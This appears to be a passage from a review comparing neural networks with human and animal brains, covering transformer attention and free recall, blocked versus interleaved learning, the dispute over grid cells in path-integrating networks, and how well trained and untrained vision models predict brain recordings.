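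CMR can also fit a head that behaves unlike a person. When $\beta$ is 1 and only the word's own contribution is retrieved, the model recalls the list in perfect order, as an ideal induction head would. The evidence for a human-like pattern therefore comes mainly from the fitted parameters, and the low distance adds little. CMR's better fit than a bell curve also adds little, because a bell curve is symmetrical about its peak and the pattern in human recall is not.

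Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether the heads mattered for ordinary text. They disabled the 10% of each model's heads that best fitted CMR and measured how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. In most models, this benefit from context shrank more than when they disabled randomly chosen heads. So the heads contribute to in-context learning, but perhaps for reasons other than their resemblance to human recall. Many are induction heads, which one would expect to matter anyway.

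The largest gap is that the equations match CMR to one two-layer mechanism, while the measurements compare CMR with attention patterns in much larger models. The mechanism that changes the keys can produce similar patterns, so the measurements don't show which mechanism a model uses. Ji-An and colleagues say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers. Patching could help settle this. If a head uses the earlier word's position, changing the position information in its query should redirect its attention.

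### Blocked and interleaved practice

How people learn a new task depends on the order of the examples. If a simple rule governs the task, they tend to learn better from blocked practice, which groups related examples together. Otherwise, they tend to do better with interleaved practice, which mixes the examples. In one study of category learning, both effects were fairly modest (0.47 standard deviations in favour of blocking and 0.33 in favour of interleaving).

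Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) reproduced both effects in a transformer. Their paper, *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, contrasts in-context learning with in-weight learning, the ordinary kind that changes a network's weights. Pavlick and Frank were also the senior researchers on the study of learned memory gates.

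One of their tasks came from an experiment in which people learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid, with the colour giving one coordinate and the animal the other. People saw only nine of the 25 combinations, one full row and one full column, and had to work out the rest. After blocked practice, 47 of 58 managed this, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved practice. Russin and colleagues added a version with the grid rotated by 45 degrees, so that changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates. Another task was to sort items with two features into two categories, using either one feature or a rotated combination of both.

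Networks trained from scratch on a single task always did better with interleaving. After blocked practice, they remembered the latest block but had largely forgotten the one before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. On the animal task, they also failed to work out the new combinations.

The team therefore first trained other networks on 12,000 tasks so that they learned to learn a new task from examples in the context, which is called metalearning. All the training tasks had a simple rule and blocked examples. The results below, in per cent correct, come from an earlier version of the paper, *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (2024).

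| New task | How the network learned it | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, simple rule | In context, with fixed weights | 99.1 | 88.9 |
| Categories, rotated | With further changes to the weights | 61.8 | 100 |
| Animals, simple rule | In context, with fixed weights | 100 | 23.3 |
| Animals, rotated | With further changes to the weights | 63.0 | 100 |

Russin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of errors the network makes. When the network can work out the rule from the context, it makes few errors, so gradient descent barely changes the weights and there is little forgetting. When it can't, its errors cause large changes to the weights, and learning each block overwrites what it learned from the previous one.

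The match with people is less neat than the table suggests, because its rows measure different things. The simple-rule rows give accuracy on new items before any further training, while the rotated rows give accuracy on practised items after further training. In the category task, networks given interleaved examples of a simple rule soon caught up once their weights could change. The effects are also much larger in the networks than in people. The team left out any network that scored below 90 per cent on new tasks after metalearning, and the number of answers reported for the animal task suggests that only three of the ten networks met this threshold.

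### Where the preference for blocks came from

In these networks, the advantage of blocking came from training, which had included only blocked examples. The training tasks mattered too. In a control experiment, networks with the same architecture went through metalearning on rotated animal tasks. They then solved new rotated tasks in context and did better when the examples were blocked, but they did poorly on the original version. Whether a rule is simple for these networks therefore depends on the tasks they were trained on.

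The language models are more informative, because nobody had trained them specifically on blocked versions of these tasks. On the animal task with a simple rule, Llama 2 scored 93.9 per cent with blocked examples and 83.0 per cent with interleaved ones. GPT-3.5 scored 96.3 and 78.8 per cent, but it had fewer trials and the difference was not statistically significant on its own. Both models did badly on the rotated task. Russin and colleagues speculate that human writing tends to put related things next to each other, so models trained on it come to rely on that ordering. Both models date from 2023, and current ones might solve the task in either order.

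*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* adds evidence that the mix of training examples matters for people as well as for transformers. But this similarity doesn't mean that people and these networks learn better from blocked examples for the same reason. Russin and colleagues think that the human advantage from blocking probably also depends on the brain's architecture, including its recurrence and working-memory gates, but they tested only transformers. Training transformers and recurrent networks on equal numbers of blocked and interleaved tasks would be a fairer test, since any remaining advantage from blocking could not come from the order of the training examples.

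### Working memory or episodic memory

Learning a task easily from context can leave a weaker long-term memory of it. Russin and colleagues made learning from context harder for a network by randomly blocking its attention to some of the examples, to simulate a heavier load on working memory. The network learned more slowly and made more errors, but it remembered the task better when they later removed the examples. People show the same trade-off. In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025), Frank explains that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory. In the network, the trade-off follows almost directly from gradient descent. The network must be able to learn in context, but it needs no special training to produce the trade-off.

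This account conflicts with the comparison to free recall. Russin and colleagues liken in-context learning to working memory, and group episodic memory with information stored in the brain's synapses, which would correspond to a network's weights. Ji-An and colleagues instead liken attention to episodic memory, and suggest that the brain could hold keys and values in fast-changing synapses in the hippocampus. Attention may resemble both kinds of memory because both can use a cue to retrieve a stored item. But a person can remember an event years later, while a language model loses whatever it learned in context once the text is gone, unless something else has stored it. In-context learning is therefore closer to working memory in how long it lasts, even if some attention heads retrieve words in a pattern like that of free recall.

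## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

The transformer modelled on the hippocampus learned position codes that resembled the brain's grid cells. Other researchers had already reported grid cells in networks trained only to track their own position, and presented this as a sign that the task itself leads to a brain-like code. Critics then trained thousands of similar networks and found that the grids depended on how researchers encoded the correct positions used for training.

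### Four facts about grid cells

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Someone who walks 3 metres north and 4 metres east in the dark can work out that the starting point is 5 metres away.

Grid cells probably help the brain do this. They lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, and neuroscientists first described them in rats in 2005. A grid cell fires at many locations in a room, unlike a place cell, which fires at only one or a few. These locations form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor, so each has six neighbours at the corners of a hexagon.

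Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, pick out four facts that a theory of grid cells should explain:

- Hexagonal firing: the lattice is hexagonal, not square or irregular.
- Shifted copies: grid cells come in modules. All the cells of a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts but not rotated.
- Several modules: a rodent has a handful of modules, each with its own lattice.
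- Conjunctive cells: some neurons fire on a module's lattice, but only when the animal faces a particular direction.

A corridor with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, shows why the second and third facts are useful. Suppose module A has three cells, each firing at every third position, and module B has four cells, each firing at every fourth. One cell in A fires at positions 1, 4, 7 and 10, and one in B fires at 3, 7 and 11. If both are active, the animal must be at 7. Together, the seven cells can distinguish all 12 positions, whereas seven place cells that each fire at one position could distinguish only seven.

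The code is also easy to update. When the animal takes one step to the right, the activity in each module shifts by one cell, wherever the animal started. If the cells fired at unrelated positions instead, the brain would have to learn separately how each combination of active cells changes after a step.

Conjunctive cells may move the activity along. In continuous attractor models, which theorists wire by hand, each grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice. The conjunctive cells most active when the animal heads east send signals back to grid cells whose lattice lies slightly further east, so running east pushes the activity in that direction. According to Dorrell and Whittington, connections estimated from the timing of real neurons' spikes match this shifted pattern.

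When researchers removed one type of glutamate receptor from this part of the brain in mice, the grid cells lost their pattern, other cells that signal location kept theirs, and the mice got worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington consider the behavioural evidence strong. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, were more cautious, because grid cells are difficult to separate cleanly from the neurons around them.

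### The networks of 2018

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks of 100 noisy units on path integration. At each step, a network received the speed and direction of a simulated animal and had to output the animal's $x$ and $y$ coordinates. The loss combined the error in position with penalties on large weights and high activity.

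After training, some units fired at locations that formed a regular lattice. Others fired along a wall (border units) or in parallel bands, and researchers have reported cells of both kinds in the entorhinal cortex. The border units appeared early in training and the grid-like ones later. The order is roughly the same in young rats, which have border cells at about two weeks and mature grid cells at about four. Cueva and Wei concluded that such cells may be a natural way to represent space efficiently.

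In a square arena, though, the lattices tended to be rectangular, and they came closer to triangular only in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Real grid cells usually have hexagonal firing patterns even in square rooms. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have probably been in rooms of several shapes, and suggested raising rats in a single square environment to see whether their grids become square.

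In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that hexagonal grids appeared in a larger network. Their network had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells instead of giving coordinates. Each place cell's activity fell off from a central point along a Gaussian, or bell, curve. An LSTM tracked the movements, and the grid-like units were in a separate layer after it. They wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

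Sorscher and colleagues later compared these units with real cells. A common measure, the grid score, is high when a cell's firing map looks the same after being rotated 60 degrees. The units in Banino's network scored no higher than maps made by smoothing random noise. Their activity also usually stopped changing when the simulated animal walked past where a wall had been during training, whereas real grid cells continue to signal position there.

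### Why one kind of target favours a regular pattern

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, had by then proposed an explanation of when grids appear. It concerns the last step of the task, where the hidden units have to produce the activity of the place cells. For a single hidden unit, the problem is

$$\min_{g}\;\|P - g\,g^{T}P\|^2 + c(g) \qquad \text{subject to } g^{T}g = 1$$

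$P$ is a table of the target activity, with a row for each position and a column for each place cell. The vector $g$ is the hidden unit's firing map, and $gg^{T}P$ is the best reconstruction of $P$ from that unit alone. The term $c(g)$ penalises negative activity.

Leaving the penalty aside, the best $g$ is the strongest pattern in the covariance of the targets, $PP^{T}$, which records how similar the place cells' activity is at any two positions. If identical place cells cover the room evenly, and one ignores the effects of its walls, the patterns to choose from are waves. The strength of each wave is the power of the place cell's shape $p$ at that frequency:

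$$\lambda(k) = |\tilde{p}(k)|^2$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the Fourier transform of $p$, which measures how much of each frequency $k$ the shape contains. The firing map that helps the network most is therefore a wave at the target's strongest frequency.

The shape that Sorscher and colleagues used has a peak surrounded by a zone where activity drops below its baseline. One way to make it is to subtract a wide Gaussian from a narrow one, which gives a difference of Gaussians. In one dimension,

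$$p(x) = \alpha_E\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

$$\tilde{p}(k) \propto \alpha_E\sigma_E\, e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I\, e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

where the $\alpha$s are the heights and the $\sigma$s the widths. Take a centre with height 1 and width 1, and a surround with height 0.5 and width 2. The transform is then $e^{-k^2/2} - e^{-2k^2}$. For the centre alone, which is a plain Gaussian, it is just $e^{-k^2/2}$. Squaring each gives the power.

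| Frequency $k$ | Power, plain Gaussian | Power, difference of Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The plain Gaussian is strongest at frequency 0, which is a constant level of activity with no pattern at all. In the difference of Gaussians, the surround exactly cancels the centre at frequency 0, and both curves are too smooth to contain much of the high frequencies. The maximum lies in between, at

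$$k^{*2} = \frac{2}{\sigma_I^2-\sigma_E^2}\,\ln\frac{\alpha_I\sigma_I^3}{\alpha_E\sigma_E^3}$$

which gives 0.96 here, or a wave that repeats every 6.5 units of length. Nothing in this calculation refers to movement or path integration.

On a two-dimensional floor, waves of the preferred frequency fit the targets equally well whatever their direction, so the penalty on negative activity determines which combination of waves is best. Two waves at right angles add up to a square lattice with values from −2 to 2. Three waves whose directions differ by 120 degrees add up to a hexagonal lattice with values from −1.5 to 3. The hexagonal lattice's dips are shallower relative to its peaks, so it better suits units whose activity can't go below zero.

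Sorscher and colleagues compared three architectures: a simple recurrent network, Banino's LSTM design, and a feedforward network that received place cell activity and did no path integration. All three learned square grids when the place cells were broad and had no surround, which the theory explains by the way waves fit into a small room. When the place cells had a surround, all three learned irregular patterns. They learned hexagonal grids when the place cells had a surround and the networks were also barred from using negative values (for activity in the recurrent networks and for weights in the feedforward one).

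### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often training networks on path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated room 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, activation function, optimiser, target and other settings. They counted a network as having learned the task if it located the animal to within 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one of its hidden units had a grid score above a threshold.

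Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but Schaeffer and colleagues report possible grid cells in fewer than 10 per cent of those networks. This percentage depends on which settings the team tried. They deliberately concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so a wider search would probably have found an even smaller percentage.

Which networks developed grids is more informative than what percentage did. Networks that had to output coordinates or had Gaussian place cells didn't develop them. Grids required place cells with a particular kind of surround. Earlier papers had described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published code used a difference of softmaxes, which gives the centre and the surround about the same total rather than the same height. When they trained networks with equal heights,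 no grids formed. The calculation above explains why. With heights of 1 and widths of 1 and 2, the power is 1 at frequency 0 and only 0.14 at the next peak.

Networks often failed to form grids even when the target had a suitable shape. Schaeffer and colleagues closely searched the range of heights for which the theory predicts grids. Only one of 1,086 runs had better grid scores than networks with the usual target, and two more runs with the same settings but different seeds scored poorly. Recurrent networks often reach different solutions from different seeds, but most of the solutions here had no grids. The width of the place cells also mattered, with grids forming readily at 12 cm and much less often at 11 or 13 cm.

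The grids that did form lacked some of the properties of real ones. Almost every network had a single module, and its spacing grew with the width of the target place cells' firing fields. Researchers could therefore set the spacing by choosing the width, so the networks didn't predict the spacing found in the brain. Networks trained on target place cells with several firing fields of various sizes, as real ones have, located the animal just as accurately but had no grids.

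These networks nevertheless predict recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice do. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the networks predict well because their activity is high-dimensional, which gives a linear mapping more patterns to combine, but they describe their evidence as preliminary.

### The reply and the further rebuttals

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results agree with the theory, because grids appear reliably where it predicts them and not elsewhere. This is largely true for the choice of target. The theory predicts that the surround matters, so a network that lacks both a surround and grids is not a counterexample.

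But the theory could be right even if path integration doesn't generally produce grids. If grids need a special target, path integration alone isn't enough to produce them. In the short summary of their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues name centre-surround outputs as essential, but in the highlights they state only that networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells".

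The two groups also disagreed about how sensitive grids are to place cell width. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, report that the reply showed grids at every width tested between 11 and 13 cm, in networks of 4,096 units. Their own networks had 1,024. They repeated their test with the larger networks, at widths from 8 to 20 cm, and again found that grids were highly sensitive to the width.

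Sorscher's group had also released code in which Gaussian place cells led to grids, although square ones. This network was a more complex LSTM, similar to Banino's, and dropout silenced a random half of its grid layer's units during training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the grids disappeared when they reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimiser. The network still path-integrated well, so the task did not require the original settings.

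They also tested the role of nonnegative activity. When they switched networks with the usual target to units whose activity can't go negative, hexagonal scores rose, as the theory predicts. But square scores rose even more, and the same networks contained both hexagonal and square lattices. The theory describes the best solution to a simplified problem, and gradient descent in a full recurrent network doesn't always reach it.

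In another rebuttal, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) examined whether the theory's assumptions hold in the brain. The theory requires place cells that have a surround and cover space evenly, but real place cells lack the surround and cluster around borders, landmarks and rewards. The researchers concluded that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

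Dorrell and Whittington take a middle position. They don't think sensitivity to settings rules out the theory, since evolution could have found the right ones. They see the surround as the more serious problem, because the theory requires it and there is no evidence that the brain has it.

### What came from the target and what from the task

The dispute did not settle whether path integration contributes to the grids. To answer this, the table combines experiments that change the target with experiments that remove path integration, all in networks with nonnegative activity.

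| | Target favours one spatial frequency | Target similarity simply falls with distance |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | Hexagonal grids, in two orientations 30 degrees apart | Place cells, given enough neurons |
| Path integration | One module of hexagonal grids with a shared orientation | Accurate navigation, but hardly ever grids |

The hexagons appear in the left-hand column whether or not the network path-integrates, so they come mainly from the training target and the constraint that activity can't be negative. Path integration aligns the grids' orientations. This matters because a single rule can update all the cells in a module only if their grids are shifted copies of one another, with no rotation.

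The designer's choice of target largely settled the hexagonal pattern before training began, because the shape of each target cell's surround already favoured a certain spacing. This is the problem with target encodings from the first section, but it is hard to notice here because the target doesn't look like the result. Each target cell fired in only one place, the design contained no lattice, and the networks learned their weights by gradient descent, so anyone who saw only the bottom left result would naturally credit the task for the hexagons.

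Schaeffer and colleagues think that researchers chose such targets because they were looking for grids, but the result would be just as hard to interpret if they had chosen them for another reason. To help interpret it, researchers can train a network on the same target without the task, as with the feedforward network, or keep the task and express the same right answers in another form, such as coordinates. If the network in the second check still solves the task but without the brain-like pattern, success at the task didn't require the pattern.

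Constraints on a network can have the same effect as training targets. The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine also developed hexagonal modules when it learned to path-integrate, but its designers had already divided the network into modules. The hexagons were therefore better evidence about learning than the number of modules.

### Several modules from nonlinear decoding

Dorrell and Whittington explain why most of the trained networks had only one module. In the corridor example, the animal is at position 7 only when two particular cells are both active. A linear decoder can only add up their activity, which gives 2 at position 7 but also 1 at positions 1, 3, 4, 10 and 11, where just one of the cells fires. A nonlinear decoder can ignore sums below 2. Networks that have to produce place cells through a linear layer therefore gain little from a second module.

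Dorrell, Whittington and others had earlier proposed an objective that rewards nonlinear decoding:

$$\mathcal{L} = \iint \chi(x,x')\; e^{-\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2/2\sigma^2}\; dp(x)\,dp(x')$$

For every pair of positions $x$ and $x'$, the exponential penalises codes $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ that are too similar. The function $\chi$ sets how much each pair counts, and $dp$ weights positions by how often the animal visits them. The exponential is 1 if the codes are identical, 0.61 if they are a distance $\sigma$ apart, and 0.01 at $3\sigma$. Moving two codes further apart therefore reduces the penalty by almost nothing if they are already distinct, so the code improves mainly where different positions have similar codes.

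They then searched for the best code under each combination of requirements, keeping activity nonnegative and its overall strength fixed, and using fewer neurons than positions.

| | No path integration | Path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear objective | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear objective | Cells with several irregular firing fields | Several grid modules |

With more neurons than positions, place cells were the best code in every case.

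Grid cells are therefore not the most efficient way to represent position alone. In the corridor, every cell in module A responds identically at positions 1 and 4. Irregular fields would avoid this shared ambiguity, but they would make path integration much harder. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grids are the most efficient code that also allows path integration, given that activity is limited and can't be negative. On this account, the task matters a great deal, but training on it with any convenient target isn't enough to produce grid cells.

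They know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution. One is their own, and the other is by Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others, who trained recurrent networks without place cell targets. So the critics also think optimisation can produce grid cells, given a suitable objective.

These objectives are easier to justify than a surround that real place cells lack, since any animal that navigates needs to tell places apart and update its position. Still, the people who designed these objectives already knew about grid cells. The model by Schaeffer's group also includes a term that makes distances between codes match short distances in space. Dorrell and Whittington show that such a term can favour one spatial frequency, much as a difference of Gaussians does, and that this frequency depends on a length the researcher chooses. They find it reassuring that several ways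 of expressing the same general requirements lead to grids, because this makes it less likely that one arbitrary choice is responsible.

### The missing conjunctive cells

None of these models explains the conjunctive cells. The models with several modules can't, because of their architecture. They update position by

$$g(x+\Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\,g(x)$$

with a separate weight matrix $W$ for each movement $\Delta x$. The movement selects the weights and never appears as activity, so no unit can respond to a combination of place and direction.

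A standard recurrent network receives movement as an input, so it could in principle develop conjunctive cells that shift the activity. Sorscher and colleagues found some encouraging signs in their network. Its stable states formed a continuous, torus-shaped surface, a two-dimensional counterpart of the line attractors in models of the prefrontal cortex. When they sorted the units by the position of their grids, the average connections resembled those of hand-wired attractor models.

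But the networks may not rely on their grid cells for path integration. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2022), in *Coherently Remapping Toroidal Cells But Not Grid Cells*, attribute it to another group of units. Dorrell and Whittington describe these units as band-like and report that the networks can path-integrate without their grid cells. They cite an explanation by Chu and colleagues, in which the network splits movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems and tracks each with a ring of band-like units. The network then combines the bands into grids because grids help it match its training target.

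If this is right, even well-formed grids in such a network resemble the brain's in activity but not in role. Dorrell and Whittington expect that combining the best parts of existing models could produce one that accounts for all four facts. To match the brain's mechanism, the combined model would need conjunctive cells that shift activity from one grid cell to the next. Silencing those cells should stop the network from tracking its position.

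## Predicting brain recordings with trained and untrained networks

The navigation networks predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did, even though the networks may track position differently from mice. Predictions like these are among the most common evidence that a network resembles a brain. In many studies of vision and language, researchers fit a linear mapping from a network's activity to brain recordings from people looking at pictures or reading sentences. Some researchers have also tested networks with random weights, and a few of these predicted the recordings surprisingly well. Such a result suggests that the resemblance comes from the network's architecture, but an untrained network can also score well because it responds to something simple, such as the brightness of a picture or the length of a sentence.

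### Size, training and images in one family of models

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight DINOv3 models from scratch and compared them on one factor at a time. DINOv3 is a family of vision transformers from Meta that learn from images without labels.

| Factor | What varied | What stayed the same |
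|---|---|---|
| Training length | 0 to 10 million steps | 7 billion parameters, 1.7 billion images |
| Size | 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters | 5 million steps, 1.7 billion images |
| Type of image | Everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells | 300 million parameters, 10 million images |

The brain data came from two sources. Eight people each saw 10,000 scenes in an fMRI scanner, and four people saw 22,500 pictures during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows when activity changes. Raugel and colleagues computed three scores:

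- The encoding score is the correlation between the predicted and the measured activity.
- The spatial score shows whether deeper layers best predict brain regions further from V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see.
- The temporal score shows whether deeper layers best predict later brain activity.

Before training, the largest model had an fMRI encoding score of 0.03, averaged over voxels (the small cubes of tissue that fMRI measures). After training, the average was 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. These scores are correlations, which have to be squared to compare shares of explained variance. The architecture alone therefore provides roughly a ninth of the variance explained after training, although the untrained score is a third of the trained one.

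The untrained network did even worse on the other two scores, the spatial and the temporal. Both were negative before training because the network's deepest layers were best at predicting the brain's earliest and simplest responses. Training put the layers in the right order, raising the spatial score to about 0.4 and the temporal score to about 0.96. The temporal score was halfway to its final value after 0.7 per cent of the training, the encoding score after 2 per cent and the spatial score after 4 per cent.

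Model size affected the encoding scores less than training did. The scores of the four models compared for size were 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107, from smallest to largest, so a fifty-fold increase in parameters added only 0.011. Most of the gain was in higher regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. Some of it may only reflect the larger number of features available to the mapping, as with the navigation networks. Size was the only part of the architecture that varied, so the study can't show how a convolutional network would have done with the same training.

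Training on any of the three types of image improved all three scores, but everyday photographs improved them most, even in V1. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because people's brains have experienced such scenes but not cells or satellite views. A less interesting explanation may be that the pictures shown in the scanner were also everyday scenes, so the models trained on cells or satellite views were tested on images unlike any in their training. Showing people satellite images as well would help to separate the two explanations.

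The models came to match V1 early in training and the prefrontal cortex late. They took longer to match regions that are farther from V1 (a correlation of 0.91) and that expand more between infancy and adulthood (0.88). Raugel and colleagues see a parallel with the development of the human cortex. But regions far from V1 also tend to expand more, mature later and respond more slowly, so these correlations may reflect a single gradient across the cortex. The brain data also came only from adults. Infant data would test the parallel more directly, and *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* compares babies' brain responses with both untrained and fully trained networks.

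### Different architectures before and after training

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared a much wider range of designs in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. What appears to be the preprint, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, describes 224 models, chosen to allow comparisons between models that differed in one property. With other factors held constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted high-level visual cortex about equally well, as did models with very different training objectives, such as learning from images alone or from images paired with text. The set of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

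This agrees with the DINOv3 results, but models with equal scores may not resemble the brain equally well. Many of the models scored similarly although their internal representations clearly differed, and Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard mappings between models and brains may be too flexible. If the mapping can compensate for the differences between a convolutional network and a transformer, the score will understate the effect of architecture.

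Another explanation is that the score depends mainly on a few features that all trained networks represent. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, meaning separate patterns of variation in a network's activity across images. The dimensions that best matched the human brain were those that recurred in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. This supports the idea that different systems converge, though only on a small number of dimensions. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* points out that it was still unclear whether such shared representations concern object categories or simpler properties such as edges and colours.

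Untrained architectures differ more in how well they predict brain recordings. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, tested networks with random weights against recordings from monkeys and people. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some convolutional ones came very close to classic pretrained models. These networks shrank the image grid by pooling neighbouring positions while greatly increasing the number of filters. Each random filter responds to an arbitrary local pattern, and pooling roughly preserves where it occurred. The same changes helped other architectures much less, so having many random features isn't enough to predict the recordings well.

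In their commentary on the result, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) accept that structure alone can help explain why models match brains. But in such a study, the researchers still fit a mapping from the untrained network's features to brain recordings. With thousands of random features available, the fit can give most weight to those that happen to be useful, so the match depends on the brain data as well as the network.

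Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, used an algorithm to search for architectures that match the brain. With random weights, the architectures it found scored higher than pretrained image classifiers. This shows how much an architecture can contribute, but the search was itself a kind of training on brain data that adjusted the design instead of the weights, much as evolution might.

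Conwell's and Kazemian's results are compatible if architecture and training interact. A convolutional network has useful local filters and pooling from the start, while a transformer has to learn something that serves the same purpose. After enough training, the two predict brain recordings about equally well.

### An untrained network that seemed to beat trained ones

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) reported a more extreme result, in which training made a network less like V1. The network had three convolutional layers and learned to sort images 32 pixels across into ten categories. Leutenegger trained it with backpropagation and with three rules that the brain could more plausibly use. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights, predictive coding reduces prediction errors within each layer,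 and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) changes a connection according to which of the two neurons it joins fires first.

Leutenegger then compared the first layer with V1 by representational similarity analysis (RSA), using fMRI from three people who had seen 720 pictures.

| Network | Pictures classified correctly | RSA score for V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 |
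| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 |

The scores are low partly because the recordings are noisy. One person's data matched the average of the other two with a score of only 0.051. Still, the ranking was stable across five seeds, and Leutenegger concluded that architecture mattered more than the learning rule in early visual cortex.

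The networks had trained on pictures 32 pixels across, but Leutenegger had enlarged the input to 224 pixels, a standard size, for the comparison with the brain. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), Leutenegger varied this size. At 32 pixels, the untrained and backpropagation networks scored almost the same, 0.045 and 0.046. As the input grew to 224 pixels, the untrained network's score rose to 0.053 and the backpropagation network's fell to 0.023. The weights were the same at every size, so the untrained network's lead depended on a setting unrelated to how the networks learned.

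Two larger networks trained at 224 pixels also matched V1 best at low resolution, which counts against the explanation that a trained network does worst on inputs unlike those in its training. Finer detail wasn't responsible either, because the untrained network kept its lead when Leutenegger shrank the pictures to 32 pixels and then enlarged the blurred versions to 224.

### How a shared response pattern changed the ranking

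Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, later traced the untrained networks' lead to how the analysis had normalised the brain data. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every picture, so all the brain's activity patterns share a profile. If this profile stays in the data, it can hide differences between the responses to different pictures.

For example, suppose there are three voxels and the shared profile is (1, 0, −1). Pictures 1 and 2 evoke it with strength 10, and picture 3 with strength 2. Pictures 1 and 3 also add a distinctive part, (1, −2, 1), and picture 2 adds the opposite, (−1, 2, −1). The full patterns are (11, −2, −9), (9, 2, −11) and (3, −2, −1). RSA often measures the difference between two patterns as 1 minus their correlation, which gives the following.

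| Pictures compared | Difference between the distinctive parts | Difference between the full patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.14 |

The full response patterns for pictures 1 and 2 are nearly identical, although their distinctive parts are opposites. The pattern for picture 3 is less similar to the pattern for picture 1, although their distinctive parts are the same, because picture 3 evokes a weaker overall response. Comparing full patterns therefore mostly reflects how strongly each picture activates the area.

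The original analysis subtracted each voxel's average over all 12 sessions, but the 720 pictures came from a single session, so that session's own profile remained. Leutenegger compared several ways of handling this profile and repeated the analysis on the eight-person fMRI dataset that Raugel and colleagues used. Positive numbers in the table mean that the untrained network scored higher than the one trained by backpropagation.

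| Measure for V1 | Three-person data | Eight-person data |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, brain data not normalised | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| RSA, brain data normalised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| Encoding score | −0.043 | −0.054 |

With the profile left in, the untrained network did better than the trained one for every person in both datasets. Leutenegger had predicted this for the eight-person data before loading the raw recordings. Normalising within sessions removed nearly all of the untrained network's lead in one dataset and reversed it in the other. The trained network always had higher encoding scores, because the constant term in a fitted mapping absorbs whatever is common to all pictures.

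The untrained network was no better than the trained one at matching how strongly each picture drove V1. But overall response strength accounted for more of the differences between the untrained network's activity patterns, so it gained more when response strength also accounted for more of the differences in the brain data. When Leutenegger removed this component from both the network and brain data, the untrained network's lead in the eight-person data fell from +0.116 to −0.009. The effect of resolution also nearly disappeared when all of the networks' units had the same average and spread.

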